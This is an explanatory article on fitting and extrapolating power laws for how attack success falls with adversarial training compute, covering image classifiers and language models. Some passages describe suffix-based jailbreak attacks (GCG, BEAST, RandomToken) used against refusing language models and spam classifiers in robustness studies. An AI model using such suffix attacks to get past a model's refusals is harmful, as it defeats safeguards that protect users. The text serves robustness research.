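# Extrapolating Power-Law Fits of Robustness Against Adversarial Training Compute

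## What is measured: adversarial training, attack success and compute

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. An attack alters some of the training inputs so that the model answers wrongly, and the model then trains on the altered inputs paired with the correct answers. Finding those inputs takes a lot of compute, so researchers want to know how much it improves robustness. They plot the success rate of attacks against the compute used for adversarial training, fit a curve to the points, and often extend it to amounts of compute that nobody has yet used. The curve is usually a power law with a negative exponent, which is a straight, downward-sloping line when both axes are logarithmic. How reliable the extrapolation is depends first on what counts as attack success and what counts as compute.

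### Attack and training as one problem

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes adversarial examples as inputs that are almost indistinguishable from natural data but that a network classifies incorrectly. A threat model specifies what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows about the network. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual threat model lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range, with full knowledge of the network. For text, the attacker might instead add ten tokens (words or word fragments) to the end of an email to get it past a spam filter.

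Mądry and colleagues wrote training against such an attacker as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input drawn from the data $D$, $y$ is its correct label, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $S$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that the threat model allows. The loss $L$ increases as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximization is the attack, which holds the model fixed and finds the allowed change that gives the highest loss. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss on those changed inputs.

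If the inner problem could be solved exactly, a small enough loss would guarantee that no allowed change could fool the model. In practice, an attack algorithm searches for a limited number of steps, and training treats the worst change it finds as the worst possible. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from experiments that gradient-based attacks would not find changes much worse than these, but they did not prove it.

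*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) starts with a language model that already sorts text into two classes, such as spam and not spam. In each round, the researchers run the attack on 200 training examples against the current model and add the results to a pool. They then assemble 1,000 training examples, taking at most 800 from the pool and the rest from the clean data. The first round therefore mixes 200 attacked examples with 800 clean ones, and the fourth mixes 800 attacked examples with 200 clean ones. Later rounds favor recent attacks and those with a high loss. The researchers train the model on this set and save a checkpoint, which is a copy of its parameters. The next round attacks the updated model, because the old attacks may no longer work on it. After training, the researchers attack saved checkpoints on 500 validation examples,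 and each tested checkpoint supplies one point for the plot.

In adversarial training of image classifiers, the attack usually runs within every training step rather than in separate rounds. It alters each batch of images just before the model trains on it.

### Two measures of failure

The attack success rate is the share of inputs, among those the model classified correctly before the attack, that it misclassifies afterwards. Howe and colleagues exclude inputs the model already got wrong because those errors could reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness. Robust accuracy, by contrast, is the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly under attack.

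Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly, and an attack flips 180 of those. The attack success rate is 180/900, or 20%. Robust accuracy is 720/1,000, or 72%, and not the 80% that one would get by subtracting the success rate from one. The 100 inputs that were wrong from the start count against robust accuracy and do not enter the attack success rate at all. In general

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate),

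where clean accuracy is the accuracy without any attack. The two measures are complements only for a model that makes no mistakes on clean data.

The difference between attack success rate and robust accuracy matters for curves because clean accuracy can change during training. If the same model trains further until it classifies only 800 inputs correctly, and the attack flips 80 of those, the attack success rate halves to 10% while robust accuracy stays at exactly 72%. A plot of attack success rate alone would show a large gain. In the experiments of Howe and colleagues, clean accuracy mostly held steady or rose, so their curves do not have this defect, but clean accuracy is something to check before reading any slope as progress.

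The gap is similar for a published model. The best CIFAR-10 model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Its attack success rate, counted over the images it classifies correctly without an attack, is therefore about 21%, while its error rate under attack is about 26%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image models, records both accuracies for each entry (*VanillaBench*, 2026), so a reader can convert one measure into the other.

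Attack success is harder to define for models that write text freely. Howe and colleagues applied attacks to harmful requests that a model had refused, then had a second language model judge whether the new reply answered the request. The measured success rate therefore depends on the judge as well as the model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates rest on comparing rates that were not measured in the same way. A fitted curve compares checkpoints, so every point needs the same attack, the same kind of inputs and the same standard of success.

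### The attacks as measuring instruments

Most of the image data come from two attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) and AutoAttack. PGD repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then moves the image back inside the allowed region. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks that need no hand-tuning, two of them improved versions of PGD.

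The text data came from three more attacks, which all append tokens to the prompt. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) starts from an arbitrary suffix of ten tokens and uses gradients to choose promising single-token swaps, keeping the best one each time. BEAST builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time without gradients, and keeps the seven most damaging candidates at each step. RandomToken, the baseline, tries suffixes of ten random tokens until one works or the budget runs out.

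These instruments can find failures but can't show that there are no others, so a measured attack success rate is a lower bound on what the threat model permits. The bound can be loose. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and in nearly every case got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, with a drop of more than 10% for 13 models.

The attack used to evaluate a model is often stronger than the one used to train it. Howe and colleagues train against GCG with 8 to 64 iterations and test with up to 128. Bartoldson and colleagues train against PGD with 10 steps, fit their curves to results from 40 steps, and use AutoAttack only for the final scores because it takes much more compute.

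### Counting defense compute

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule of thumb that most later work uses. A forward pass through a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ FLOPs per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as many. Ordinary training on $D$ tokens therefore takes about $6ND$ FLOPs, $2ND$ for the forward pass and $4ND$ for the backward pass.

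Defense compute has two parts:

$$C_{\text{defense}} = C_{\text{search}} + C_{\text{train}}$$

Howe and colleagues count the forward and backward passes each round uses for the search and for the training, and convert the counts with the rule above. The search accounts for much of the compute. Even if one GCG iteration took only a single forward and backward pass, attacking 200 examples would take 1,600 such pairs for 8 iterations and 12,800 for 64, while training once on 1,000 examples takes 1,000. Testing the candidate suffixes requires more passes.

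Bartoldson and colleagues break down the compute used in adversarial training of image classifiers, in units of one forward pass. Each of the ten PGD steps takes two units, one for a forward pass and one for a backward pass that computes gradients for the image but not for the parameters. These steps take 20 units in total, a pass over the clean image takes one, and the training update, which uses both the clean and the attacked image, takes six. An adversarial training step therefore takes 27 units, nine times the three units of an ordinary step, and the PGD steps account for most of them.

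Conventions for counting training compute differ slightly. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) counts each backward pass as two forward passes and excludes the compute used to generate synthetic training images. A convention that multiplies every compute budget by the same factor shifts a curve horizontally on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. If the factor varies from run to run, the slope changes too.

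The horizontal axis may also show defense compute as a share of pretraining compute, the compute used for the model's original training. This is convenient for Pythia, a family of open language models, because a given number of attack iterations takes the same share at every size. All Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so pretraining a model with $N$ parameters takes about $6N \times 3\times10^{11} = 1.8\times10^{12}N$ FLOPs. The compute per attack iteration is also proportional to $N$, so $N$ cancels. For a model with a billion parameters, 0.001% of pretraining is $1.8\times10^{16}$ FLOPs. In another family, the same percentage can be a different amount of compute per parameter. Howe and colleagues estimate that most sizes of Qwen2.5, a newer family, were pretrained on 10.5 trillion tokens, which makes 0.001% 35 times as many FLOPs per parameter as in Pythia.

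### What a single axis can hide

Compute is the natural common unit for such plots. On the attacker's side, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) makes a good case for it, reporting that placing different attacks on one compute axis reveals distinctions that success rates alone miss. But different recipes can use the same total compute.

In the runs of Howe and colleagues, the number of rounds, the number of attacked examples and the strength of the training attack all increase with compute along each model's curve, so the slope reflects their joint effect. The schedule also differs between models. To keep total compute similar, the researchers trained the smallest Pythia model for 60 rounds and the largest for five, and strengthened the training attack from 8 to 64 iterations over each model's schedule. Large models therefore face the strongest attack after a few rounds, and small ones only after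 dozens. Canale (2026), who reanalyzed these data in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, considers it plausible that the longer schedule inflates the compute needed to defend the small models. Larger models need fewer rounds than small ones to reach a given attack success rate but more FLOPs, so the comparison between sizes also depends on the unit of measurement.

Debenedetti and colleagues varied even more settings at once in their image experiments. They trained 320 models that differed in size, number of attack steps, length of training, loss function and use of synthetic data, sorted them by FLOPs into 19 bins, and kept the most robust model in each bin. Neighboring points on the resulting curve may have little in common except similar compute. Extrapolating the curve assumes that people will keep choosing these settings well at compute budgets where nobody has tried them.

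### Power laws, straight lines and floors

A power law has the form $y = A\,C^{-\alpha}$, where $y$ is the attack success rate, $C$ is the defense compute, $A$ is a constant that sets the height of the curve, and $-\alpha$ is the exponent. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies $y$ by the same factor. If the rate is 40% at some budget and 20% at ten times that budget, the law predicts 10% at a hundred times and 5% at a thousand. Kaplan and colleagues found power laws for the prediction loss of language models, some holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Those results are a large part of why people look for power laws elsewhere.

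Taking logarithms gives $\log y = \log A - \alpha \log C$, so a power law is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ on log-log axes, where equal distances represent equal ratios. Conversely, Zhao and Ren (2026) note in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that a constant logarithmic slope over some range of budgets implies a power law over that range, but it implies nothing outside it. A rate cannot exceed 100%, so no power law of this kind can hold at arbitrarily small budgets.

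The line may not continue at higher compute either. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their own data but pointed out that the loss must flatten before it reaches zero. The simplest way to allow for this is to add a floor $E$ that the curve approaches and never crosses: $y = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$. Only the excess over the floor, $y - E$, is then a straight line on log-log axes. Zhao and Ren describe the full curve as a plateau at small scale, followed by a power-law decline and then the floor.

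A floor can be hard to detect in the data. The law above gives rates of 40%, 20% and 10% at budgets of 1, 10 and 100. A curve with a floor of 4% that passes through the first two points gives about 11% at a budget of 100. On 500 test inputs, that difference is smaller than the sampling error, so the three measurements could not distinguish the two curves. At a budget of 10,000, the law gives 2.5%, while the curve with a floor gives 5.4% and can fall by at most another 1.4 percentage points. Yet both curves slope downward at every budget, and a power law fitted to the early points of either would have a negative exponent, so a downward line on such a plot does not show that substantial improvement will continue.

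## What a negative exponent says about further improvement

In the power law $y = A\,C^{-\alpha}$, a negative exponent means only that the attack success rate $y$ falls as defense compute $C$ rises. How fast it falls depends on the size of $\alpha$, and a seemingly small difference in $\alpha$ can change the compute needed for a given reduction in $y$ by a factor of a thousand.

### The compute needed to halve the rate

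If the defender multiplies compute by some factor $m$, the law multiplies the attack success rate by

$$\frac{A\,(mC)^{-\alpha}}{A\,C^{-\alpha}} = m^{-\alpha}.$$

The rate halves when $m^{-\alpha} = 1/2$, which gives $m = 2^{1/\alpha}$. Zhao and Ren derive the same multiplier for prediction loss. $A$ and $C$ cancel, so under the law, going from 40% to 20% takes the same multiple of compute as going from 2% to 1%.

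| $\alpha$ | Compute multiplier that halves the rate | Compute multiplier that cuts it to a tenth | Share of the rate left after ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 32% |
| 0.3 | about 10 | about 2,150 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 10 billion | 79% |
| 0.05 | about 1 million | $10^{20}$ | 89% |

The earlier example, in which the rate fell from 40% to 20% with ten times the compute, has an $\alpha$ of about 0.3. Reducing the rate from 40% to 1% takes a little over five halvings, each requiring ten times more compute, so that defender needs about 210,000 times the original compute. With $\alpha = 1$ the same improvement would take 40 times the original compute, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ about $10^{16}$ times.

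The exponent can be as small as 0.05, the value Kaplan and colleagues found for the prediction loss of language models. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) uses this value and notes that halving the loss from 6 to 3 on their plot takes a million times the compute. At this exponent, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of the improvement. The essay also warns against judging such a plot by eye. Plotting software often crops and stretches the axes until the line runs from corner to corner, so a shallow law and a steep one can look the same, and the slope has to be calculated from the numbers on the axes.

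Precision in $\alpha$ matters most when $\alpha$ is small. Raising $\alpha$ from 1.00 to 1.02 lowers the halving multiplier from 2 to 1.97, but raising it from 0.10 to 0.12 lowers the multiplier from 1,024 to about 320.

### Smaller gains per FLOP, equal gains per doubling

Differentiating the law gives the effect of a little more compute:

$$\frac{dy}{dC} = -\alpha A\,C^{-\alpha-1} = -\alpha\,\frac{y}{C}.$$

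As $C$ grows, $y$ shrinks and the denominator grows, so each added FLOP lowers $y$ by less than the one before. In the running example, with budgets in arbitrary units, the rate is falling by 12 percentage points per unit of compute at a budget of 1, by 0.6 points at 10, and by 0.03 points at 100.

Each doubling of compute multiplies the rate by $2^{-\alpha}$, whatever the starting point, which here is a cut of about 19%. The first doubling lowers the rate from 40% to about 32%. Doubling from 100 to 200 lowers it from 10% to about 8%. That is the same proportional cut, but it removes only a quarter as many percentage points and takes a hundred times as much added compute.

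Whether the defender sees steady progress therefore depends on how the budget grows. If the budget doubles every year, the rate falls by 19% every year. If the budget starts at 1 and grows by one unit a year, the first halving of the rate takes nine years and the next takes ninety more. The same straight line on log-log axes fits both cases, because the plot doesn't show time.

### Why the fit is no evidence of endless improvement

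For any positive $\alpha$ and any $A$, the quantity $A\,C^{-\alpha}$ approaches zero as $C$ grows, and every doubling of $C$ cuts it by the same proportion. A researcher who chooses this formula has assumed endless improvement before looking at the data. The fit estimates only the height and slope of the line. It cannot show the rate levelling off at 15%, for example, because no choice of $A$ and $\alpha$ describes such a curve. A good fit therefore supports a claim about how the rate fell over the measured budgets, but the prediction that it will keep falling beyond them comes from the formula alone.

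The data can be evidence on this point only if the fitted formula allows for a floor, and even then the fit can miss it. In an example from outside adversarial training, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a language model was trained on math problems by rewarding correct answers, then tested on held-out problems throughout the run. A power law with an adjustable ceiling, fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, put the ceiling at 100% correct, which means the error rate would fall toward zero as a power law. The run continued to 100,000 GPU-hours and leveled off near 65% correct, with about a third of the answers still wrong. Leaving out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the fitted ceiling to 74%.

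The exponent also depends on the formula fitted. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, a 2026 paper on training schedules, fits one set of prediction losses in two ways. The exponent's magnitude is 0.044 with no floor and 0.065 with a fitted floor of about 0.99. The larger exponent applies only to the part of the loss above the floor, and that curve never falls below it, whereas the curve with the smaller exponent falls toward zero. A reader who compared only the exponents would probably expect more improvement from the wrong curve.

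### The sign depends on what is plotted

The exponent is negative here because the vertical axis shows how often attacks succeed, which falls as robustness improves. If the axis showed robust accuracy instead, improvement would give a positive exponent. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted accuracy = constant × FLOPs$^{\alpha}$ to the most robust image classifier in each of their compute bins and obtained an exponent of 0.01. Accuracy therefore rises with compute, but ten times the compute multiplies it by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. The researchers concluded that compute alone may not solve the problem.

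If robust accuracy $r$ follows a power law with exponent 0.01, the error rate $1-r$ has a local slope of $-0.01\,r/(1-r)$ on log-log axes, not a constant slope of −0.01. The slope is −0.015 at 60% accuracy and −0.09 at 90%, so the error rate does not follow a power law. Under the fitted law, cutting the error rate from 40% to 20% would take about three trillion times the compute, and cutting it from 40% to zero would take about $10^{22}$ times. Beyond that, predicted accuracy would exceed 100%, so a rising power law for accuracy has to fail somewhere at large budgets. A falling power law for errors exceeds 100% only at small budgets, so extrapolating it to larger ones never produces an impossible value that would alert the reader to a problem.

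The choice of horizontal axis matters as much. For a spam-filtering task, Canale plotted the defense compute needed to reduce the attack success rate to 10% against the number of parameters $N$. That compute grows as $N^{0.60}$. In the same runs, it falls as $N^{-0.40}$ relative to pretraining compute, which is proportional to $N$ for these models, and drops from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The number of training examples needed also falls, as $N^{-0.42}$.

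None of them gives the speed at which further training makes a particular model more robust. Suppose every model follows $y = A(N)\,C^{-\alpha}$, with the same $\alpha$ but a height $A$ that depends on size. Solving for the compute that reaches a target rate $y^*$ gives

$$C^*(N) = \left(\frac{A(N)}{y^*}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

This grows as $N^{0.60}$ whenever $A(N)$ grows as $N^{0.60\alpha}$, whether $\alpha$ is 0.5 or 0.05. The positive exponent of 0.60 is therefore compatible with fast or very slow improvement along each model's own curve. Another exponent, also positive when the defense works, relates the compute an attacker needs to the compute the defender has used.

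### A power law for the odds

Howe and colleagues plot many of their results in terms of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and they have no upper limit. A rate of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, and 50% to odds of 1. The logarithm of the odds, or logit, can take any value, positive or negative.

Their derivation concerns attack compute, written $\kappa$, with $\rho$ for the probability that an attack succeeds. Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on this line of work, remarks on how straight the curves are when the logit of $\rho$ is plotted against the logarithm of attack compute. A straight line on those axes means

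$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b.$$

Raising 10 to the power of each side gives odds of $10^b\kappa^a$, an exact power law. Solving for $\rho$ gives

$$\rho = \frac{10^b\,\kappa^a}{1 + 10^b\,\kappa^a}.$$

While $10^b\kappa^a$ is much smaller than 1, the denominator is close to 1 and $\rho \approx 10^b\kappa^a$, so rare successes grow as a power law with exponent $a$. Once $10^b\kappa^a$ is much larger than 1, the share of attacks that fail is $1-\rho \approx 10^{-b}\kappa^{-a}$, so rare failures shrink as a power law with exponent $-a$. If $a = 1$ and the odds start at 0.01, successive tenfold increases in attack compute raise the success rate from 1% to 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. The success rate approximately follows a power law at the start of this sequence and the failure rate does at the end, but neither does in the middle.

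The same steps work for defense compute if the attack stays fixed. More defense lowers the odds of a successful attack, so the exponent changes sign. With $K$ as a constant,

$$\frac{y}{1-y} = K\,C^{-\alpha} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad y = \frac{K\,C^{-\alpha}}{1+K\,C^{-\alpha}}.$$

After a lot of adversarial training, the attack success rate follows the familiar power law, $y \approx K\,C^{-\alpha}$. After very little, almost every attack succeeds, and the share of failed attacks follows a power law with a positive exponent, $1-y \approx C^{\alpha}/K$. The success rate approaches 100% as the training budget shrinks but never exceeds it.

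To see how the slope changes in between, take the natural logarithm of the odds and differentiate with respect to $\ln C$. The local slope of the attack success rate on log-log axes is

$$\frac{d\ln y}{d\ln C} = -\alpha\,(1-y).$$

A single power law has a constant local slope, but the slope here changes whenever $y$ does. At a rate of 90%, the slope is only a tenth of its final size. Relatedly, Canale points out that counts of successful attacks cannot follow a power law once they approach the number of attempts.

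The consequences for extrapolation are large, as the table below shows for $\alpha = 0.5$. The third column gives the halving multiplier that results from treating the local slope as a permanent exponent, and the last column gives the multiplier that the log-odds form requires.

| Attack success rate | Local slope | Halving multiplier from the local slope | Halving multiplier under the log-odds form |
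|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.05 | about 1 million | 121 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 16 | 9 |
| 10% | −0.45 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 1% | −0.495 | 4.06 | 4.04 |

If the log-odds form is right, a power law fitted while most attacks still succeed greatly underestimates further improvement, while one fitted at attack success rates below about 10% is nearly correct. A shallow slope early in training is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training will not work, since it may only reflect the fact that the attack success rate cannot exceed 100%.

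Where progress appears fastest also depends on the vertical scale. In percentage points, the rate falls by $\alpha\,y(1-y)$ per unit of $\ln C$, which is greatest at 50%. On log-log axes, the same curve keeps getting steeper. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for test scores that follow an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute, and notes that the exponent alone does not determine the local slope. It also compares the S-shaped curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Both matched the scores well over the fitted range but diverged beyond it, and which one extrapolated better varied between training runs and benchmarks.

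The log-odds form fixes the problem at small budgets but not the one at large budgets. It also falls toward zero for every positive $\alpha$, so a straight line on a logit plot is no better evidence of endless improvement than a straight line on a log-log plot. Either formula needs a floor term before the data can count against endless improvement.

### When the interval includes zero

A fitted exponent has a margin of error, usually given as a 95% confidence interval, which is calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies if its assumptions hold. Suppose a fit of attack success rate against defense compute gives an exponent of −0.12, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.06. Ten times the compute would halve the rate at the lower end of the interval and raise it by about 15% at the upper end. The fit therefore doesn't establish whether robustness improves with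 compute, even though the best estimate is negative.

The best estimate implies that halving the rate would take about 320 times the compute, and the favorable end of the interval implies about 10 times. This multiplier grows without limit as the slope approaches zero, and if the slope is positive, no increase in compute halves the rate. Because the interval includes zero, it puts no upper limit on the compute a defender might need. A researcher can say that the rate is unlikely to fall by much more than half for each tenfold increase in compute, but not whether more compute helps.

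Canale provides a real example, although its exponent relates required defense compute to model size. Across all eight sizes, the estimate is 0.60, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.78, so the requirement clearly grows with size. The fairest comparison is among the four smallest models, the only ones that all trained for the same number of rounds. Their estimate is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which means larger models might need less compute than smaller ones, or almost proportionally more.

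An interval that includes zero can still show that the requirement grows more slowly than pretraining compute, which was Canale's main concern. This means an exponent below 1, or below 0.9 with a safety margin. On a task of classifying movie reviews, the estimated exponent is 0.35, with an ordinary 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.54. Canale ran eight analyses and widened the intervals so that all eight would hold together with 95% confidence. The wider interval, −0.02 to 0.68, includes zero, so by that stricter standard the requirement might not grow at all. But the whole interval is below 0.9, so Canale can still conclude that the requirement grows more slowly than pretraining compute. When an interval includes 0.9, Canale calls the result undetermined.

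The width of the interval also matters. If the slope of attack success rate against defense compute had an interval from −0.02 to 0.01, its sign would still be unknown. But even at −0.02, the favorable end, halving the rate would take $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, times the compute. A researcher could therefore say that extra compute made almost no difference over the budgets measured.

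## Whether the curve levels off: two forecasts for image classifiers

Even a precisely estimated negative exponent leaves open whether the attack success rate keeps falling or settles at a floor. Suppose the true rate is

$$y = 0.05 + 0.45\,C^{-0.3},$$

so that no amount of compute brings it below 5%. A researcher measures the rate at budgets of 1, 10 and 100 and fits a power law without a floor. The fit has an exponent of −0.243 and comes within 2.5% of all three values. Its largest miss, at a budget of 10, is under 0.7 percentage points. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, which gives a rate near 28% a standard error of about 0.45 points, so real measurements would probably not expose the mistake.

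| Budget | True rate, with a floor of 5% | Fitted power law, no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.4% |
| 10 | 27.6% | 28.2% |
| 100 | 16.3% | 16.1% |
| $10^5$ | 6.4% | 3.0% |
| $10^8$ | 5.2% | 0.6% |

The fitted exponent is also wrong. The excess over the floor falls with an exponent of −0.3, but the local slope of the whole rate $y$ is $-0.3\,(1 - 0.05/y)$, which is −0.27 at a budget of 1, −0.21 at 100 and −0.01 at $10^8$. The straight line averages the slopes over the measured range, so it understates how fast the excess shrinks and overstates how far the whole rate can fall.

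This bias can be large. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the prediction loss of six Pythia models against model size. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent and made the fit's mean squared error almost ten times larger.

Guessing the floor and subtracting it does not solve the problem, because an error in the floor distorts the exponent, as Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence*. In the example, a researcher who assumed a floor of 8% would get an exponent of −0.35 and still match all three points to within 0.7 percentage points.

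Two studies of CIFAR-10 have extrapolated robustness to larger budgets. One used a formula with no floor or ceiling, and the other used a formula with a floor.

### The 2023 forecast: a power law for accuracy

Debenedetti and colleagues fitted their power law for robust accuracy, which has an exponent $\alpha$ of 0.01, to 19 points, one from each compute bin. They trained WideResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, with 36 to 266 million parameters and compute budgets spanning two orders of magnitude. The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.76, so it accounts for about three quarters of the variance in the points. They give no confidence intervals because repeating the runs would have taken too much compute. The largest configuration trained for more than 16 days on a machine with four GPUs.

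The missing interval matters because the published exponent has only one significant figure. Their best model reached about 60%, while the record at the time was 71%. Going from 60% to 71% under the fitted law takes

$$\left(\frac{71}{60}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

times the compute. With $\alpha = 0.01$ that is about $2\times10^7$. With an exponent of 0.015 it is about $7\times10^4$, and with 0.005 about $4\times10^{14}$. All three exponents round to 0.01, so rounding alone leaves the forecast uncertain by nearly ten orders of magnitude. The qualitative conclusion, that compute alone buys little, holds across this whole range. A budget for reaching 71% does not.

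A failed reproduction adds to the doubt. One configuration followed a published recipe with a reported robust accuracy of 63.58%. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote the training code from scratch, compared it with the released code, and double-checked the settings, but got 59.92%. On the fitted curve, with an exponent of 0.01, closing that gap would take almost 400 times the compute, which is more than the range of budgets in the study. Unidentified details of the training setup thus affected accuracy more than the differences in compute did.

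They also trained a separate statistical model on 70% of the runs to predict accuracy from settings such as network size and number of attack steps. It predicted the remaining 30% well, but predicting new combinations of settings from the same collection of runs is easier than predicting the result at a larger budget.

Other formulas without a limit also give impossible values, as this one does when it exceeds 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits the line $-13.39\,\log_{10}x + 141.18$ to the average attack success rate of image models, in percent, where $x$ is the number of parameters. The line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters and is negative beyond that. The fit concerns model size and mostly untargeted disturbances, such as random noise and masks, so it provides little evidence about adversarial training.

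Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that models trained with synthetic images gained considerably more from scale than models trained without them. Their single curve can't represent this difference because it has no term for data.

### The 2024 forecast: a law with a floor

Bartoldson and colleagues included the training data in their formula. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on synthetic CIFAR-10 images from seven generator settings. Each training set held between 5 million and 100 million images, and with rare exceptions, training used each image once. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better, and 0 is a perfect match. The FIDs for the seven settings ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65.

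Their main formula for the loss is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E',$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to a model that is too small, and the second is the loss due to too little data. The floor $E'$ remains when both are unlimited. Data quality enters through two of the constants:

$$E' = E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon}, \qquad B' = B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}.$$

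The fitted exponents are $\alpha = 0.24$ for model size and $\beta = 0.23$ for data. With perfect data, the loss floor is $E = 0.48$. Worse images raise this floor because $\epsilon = 0.16$ is positive. The loss $L$ combines performance on clean and attacked images, as the training objective does.

To turn this into a curve against compute, one needs the price of a run. Bartoldson and colleagues found that training takes about $7822\,ND$ FLOPs, over a thousand times the $6ND$ of ordinary language-model training for the same $N$ and $D$. Much of the difference arises because a convolutional network applies each parameter at many positions in an image, and the attack steps multiply the total by nine. Minimizing $L$ at a fixed budget $C$ then gives $N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and $D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$, the same split that Zhao derives for any loss of this form. With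 these exponents, model and data should grow at about the same rate. Substituting the split back into the formula shows that both reducible terms shrink together:

$$L^*(C) = E' + K\,C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} = E' + K\,C^{-0.117}.$$

Halving the excess over the floor therefore takes about 370 times the compute.

The researchers first estimated the formula's main constants from runs on the best dataset, then held those constants fixed while they estimated the effect of data quality from three more datasets. They left two other datasets, with FIDs of 14.26 and 1.76, out of the fit, and the formula accurately predicted the losses on them. This is good evidence that the formula captures the effect of data quality, but weaker evidence about compute, since the held-out runs used the same network sizes and no larger datasets.

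The formula fit well, but not when the researchers included the worst dataset. They also left out small models trained on large, high-quality datasets. These models had higher losses than the formula predicted, but including them raised the floor only from 0.48 to 0.49.

### The same runs without a floor

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a plain power law, with no floor, to the lowest loss at each compute budget. For the dataset with an FID of 1.76, this law gives a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ FLOPs. The main formula gives 0.61 for the same data and budget. Its floor is 0.56, so the plain power law forecasts a loss below the minimum the main formula allows.

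The regression line accuracy = $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$ converts a loss $L$ into robust accuracy, so the losses of 0.50 and 0.61 correspond to accuracies of 88% and 80%. To see where the main formula for the best dataset diverges from a pure power law, we can draw the power law through the formula's values at $10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOPs, both within the range of the training runs. The last budget before the large ones, $1.4\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, is that of the record model described below.

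| Training compute (FLOPs) | Robust accuracy, pure power law for the loss | Robust accuracy, law with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ | 70% | 70% |
| $1.4\times10^{21}$ | 75.0% | 73.7% |
| $10^{25}$ | 89% | 80% |
| $10^{30}$ | 101% | 83% |

These exponents show the bias from the worked example in a real case. The pure law has an exponent of −0.035, less than a third the size of the −0.117 exponent for the excess over the floor. The pure law again gives the more optimistic forecast despite its smaller exponent, and that forecast is impossible at $10^{30}$.

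The record model, which was held out of the main fit, provides a modest test of the formula at larger scale. It has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images. By the compute rule, that took about $1.4\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, nearly six times the largest budget in the main fit. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 73.71%. The formula describes accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to be about one point higher, so the comparable figure is perhaps 74.7%. That is within about a point of the prediction from the law with a floor and even closer to the prediction from the law without one. The training set also included some real CIFAR-10 images, which may have raised the model's accuracy slightly. The result is useful evidence of the formula's near-term accuracy, but it cannot establish whether a floor exists.

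The study was a good guide to allocating compute. At the previous record holder's compute budget, the formula favored a smaller network and more data. A network with 79 million parameters, less than a third of the previous model's size, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the earlier model.

### Where the 90% comes from

The study's main forecast is a plateau near 90%, calculated by putting the floor of 0.48 into the regression line, which gives 89.8%. That floor is for hypothetical data with an FID of 0. The same calculation gives lower plateaus for data that the study's generators could produce.

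| Image quality (FID) | Floor of the loss | Ceiling on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (hypothetical) | 0.48 | 90% |
| 1.65 | 0.56 | 84% |
| 6.79 | 0.67 | 76% |
| 14.26 | 0.74 | 70% |

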